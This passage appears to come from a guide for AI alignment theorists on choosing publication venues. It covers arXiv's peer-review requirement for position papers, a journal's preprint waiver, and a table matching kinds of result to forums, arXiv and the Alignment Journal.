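The second obstacle concerns essays. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Acceptance at a workshop generally isn't enough. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many little more than annotated bibliographies, and language models had made them easy to produce.

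This affects research agendas and essays arguing that a framing is mistaken. It shouldn't affect a paper whose main content is a theorem or a counterexample, but moderators have to tell the two apart quickly. An author can help by stating the result as a numbered proposition, with its proof, near the beginning. For example, "No procedure that sees only the lamp agent's behaviour can recover *p*" is clearer than "Behaviour alone can't reveal everything an agent knows", and sounds more like a result than a position.

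arXiv requires a position paper to pass peer review before posting it, but the journal requires a preprint before it reviews anything. The journal therefore waives its preprint requirement for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow, as long as the author explains this when submitting. The journal doesn't say whether this exception covers people who have written an ordinary paper but can't find an endorser. They could email the editors, or use PhilPapers if the work is philosophical enough.

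### Matching results to venues

These matches assume an author who works alone and can use any of the venues:

| Result | Start with | Possible next step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-formed idea | Quick take | Forum post, once it is precise | It needs objections, and a reviewer couldn't yet say whether it was correct |
| Research agenda | Forum post | Yearly updates to the post | It will change, and both arXiv and the journal may turn it away |
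| Partial proof | Forum post that states the missing lemma | arXiv, if the part already proved is useful alone | A reader may supply the lemma or improve the bound within weeks |
| Counterexample to a forum post | Comment on that post | A short post of its own | People who rely on the claim are most likely to see it there |
| Counterexample to a published guarantee | arXiv | Alignment Journal | People will go on citing the guarantee, so they need a correction they can cite too |
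| Impossibility theorem | arXiv, with a summary on a forum | Alignment Journal, or a theory conference if it concerns learning | The proof deserves an expert's time and the statement is unlikely to change |
| Refutation of an informal argument | Forum post | Alignment Journal, if the argument is in published work | Its defenders can say whether they meant what the author refuted |
| Failed formalisation with a known reason | Forum post | Alignment Journal, if the reason applies to definitions others use | Readers can test the reason on their own definitions |
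| Failed approach without a known reason | Quick take | None, unless somebody finds the reason | The journal requires a reason, and a reader may be able to supply it |

Posting work on a forum shouldn't prevent an author from submitting it to the journal later. The journal's ban on publishing the same work twice covers journals and conferences, and it encourages preprints. An author who plans to submit to a conference should check its anonymity rules before posting.

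The theorist with the failed definitions could begin by posting each definition, the case that broke it and her explanation of what they had in common. If nobody replies within a few months, she has a public record and has lost little. If two people write that the explanation also rules out definitions they were working on, she has the best evidence she could give an editor that people need the paper now.
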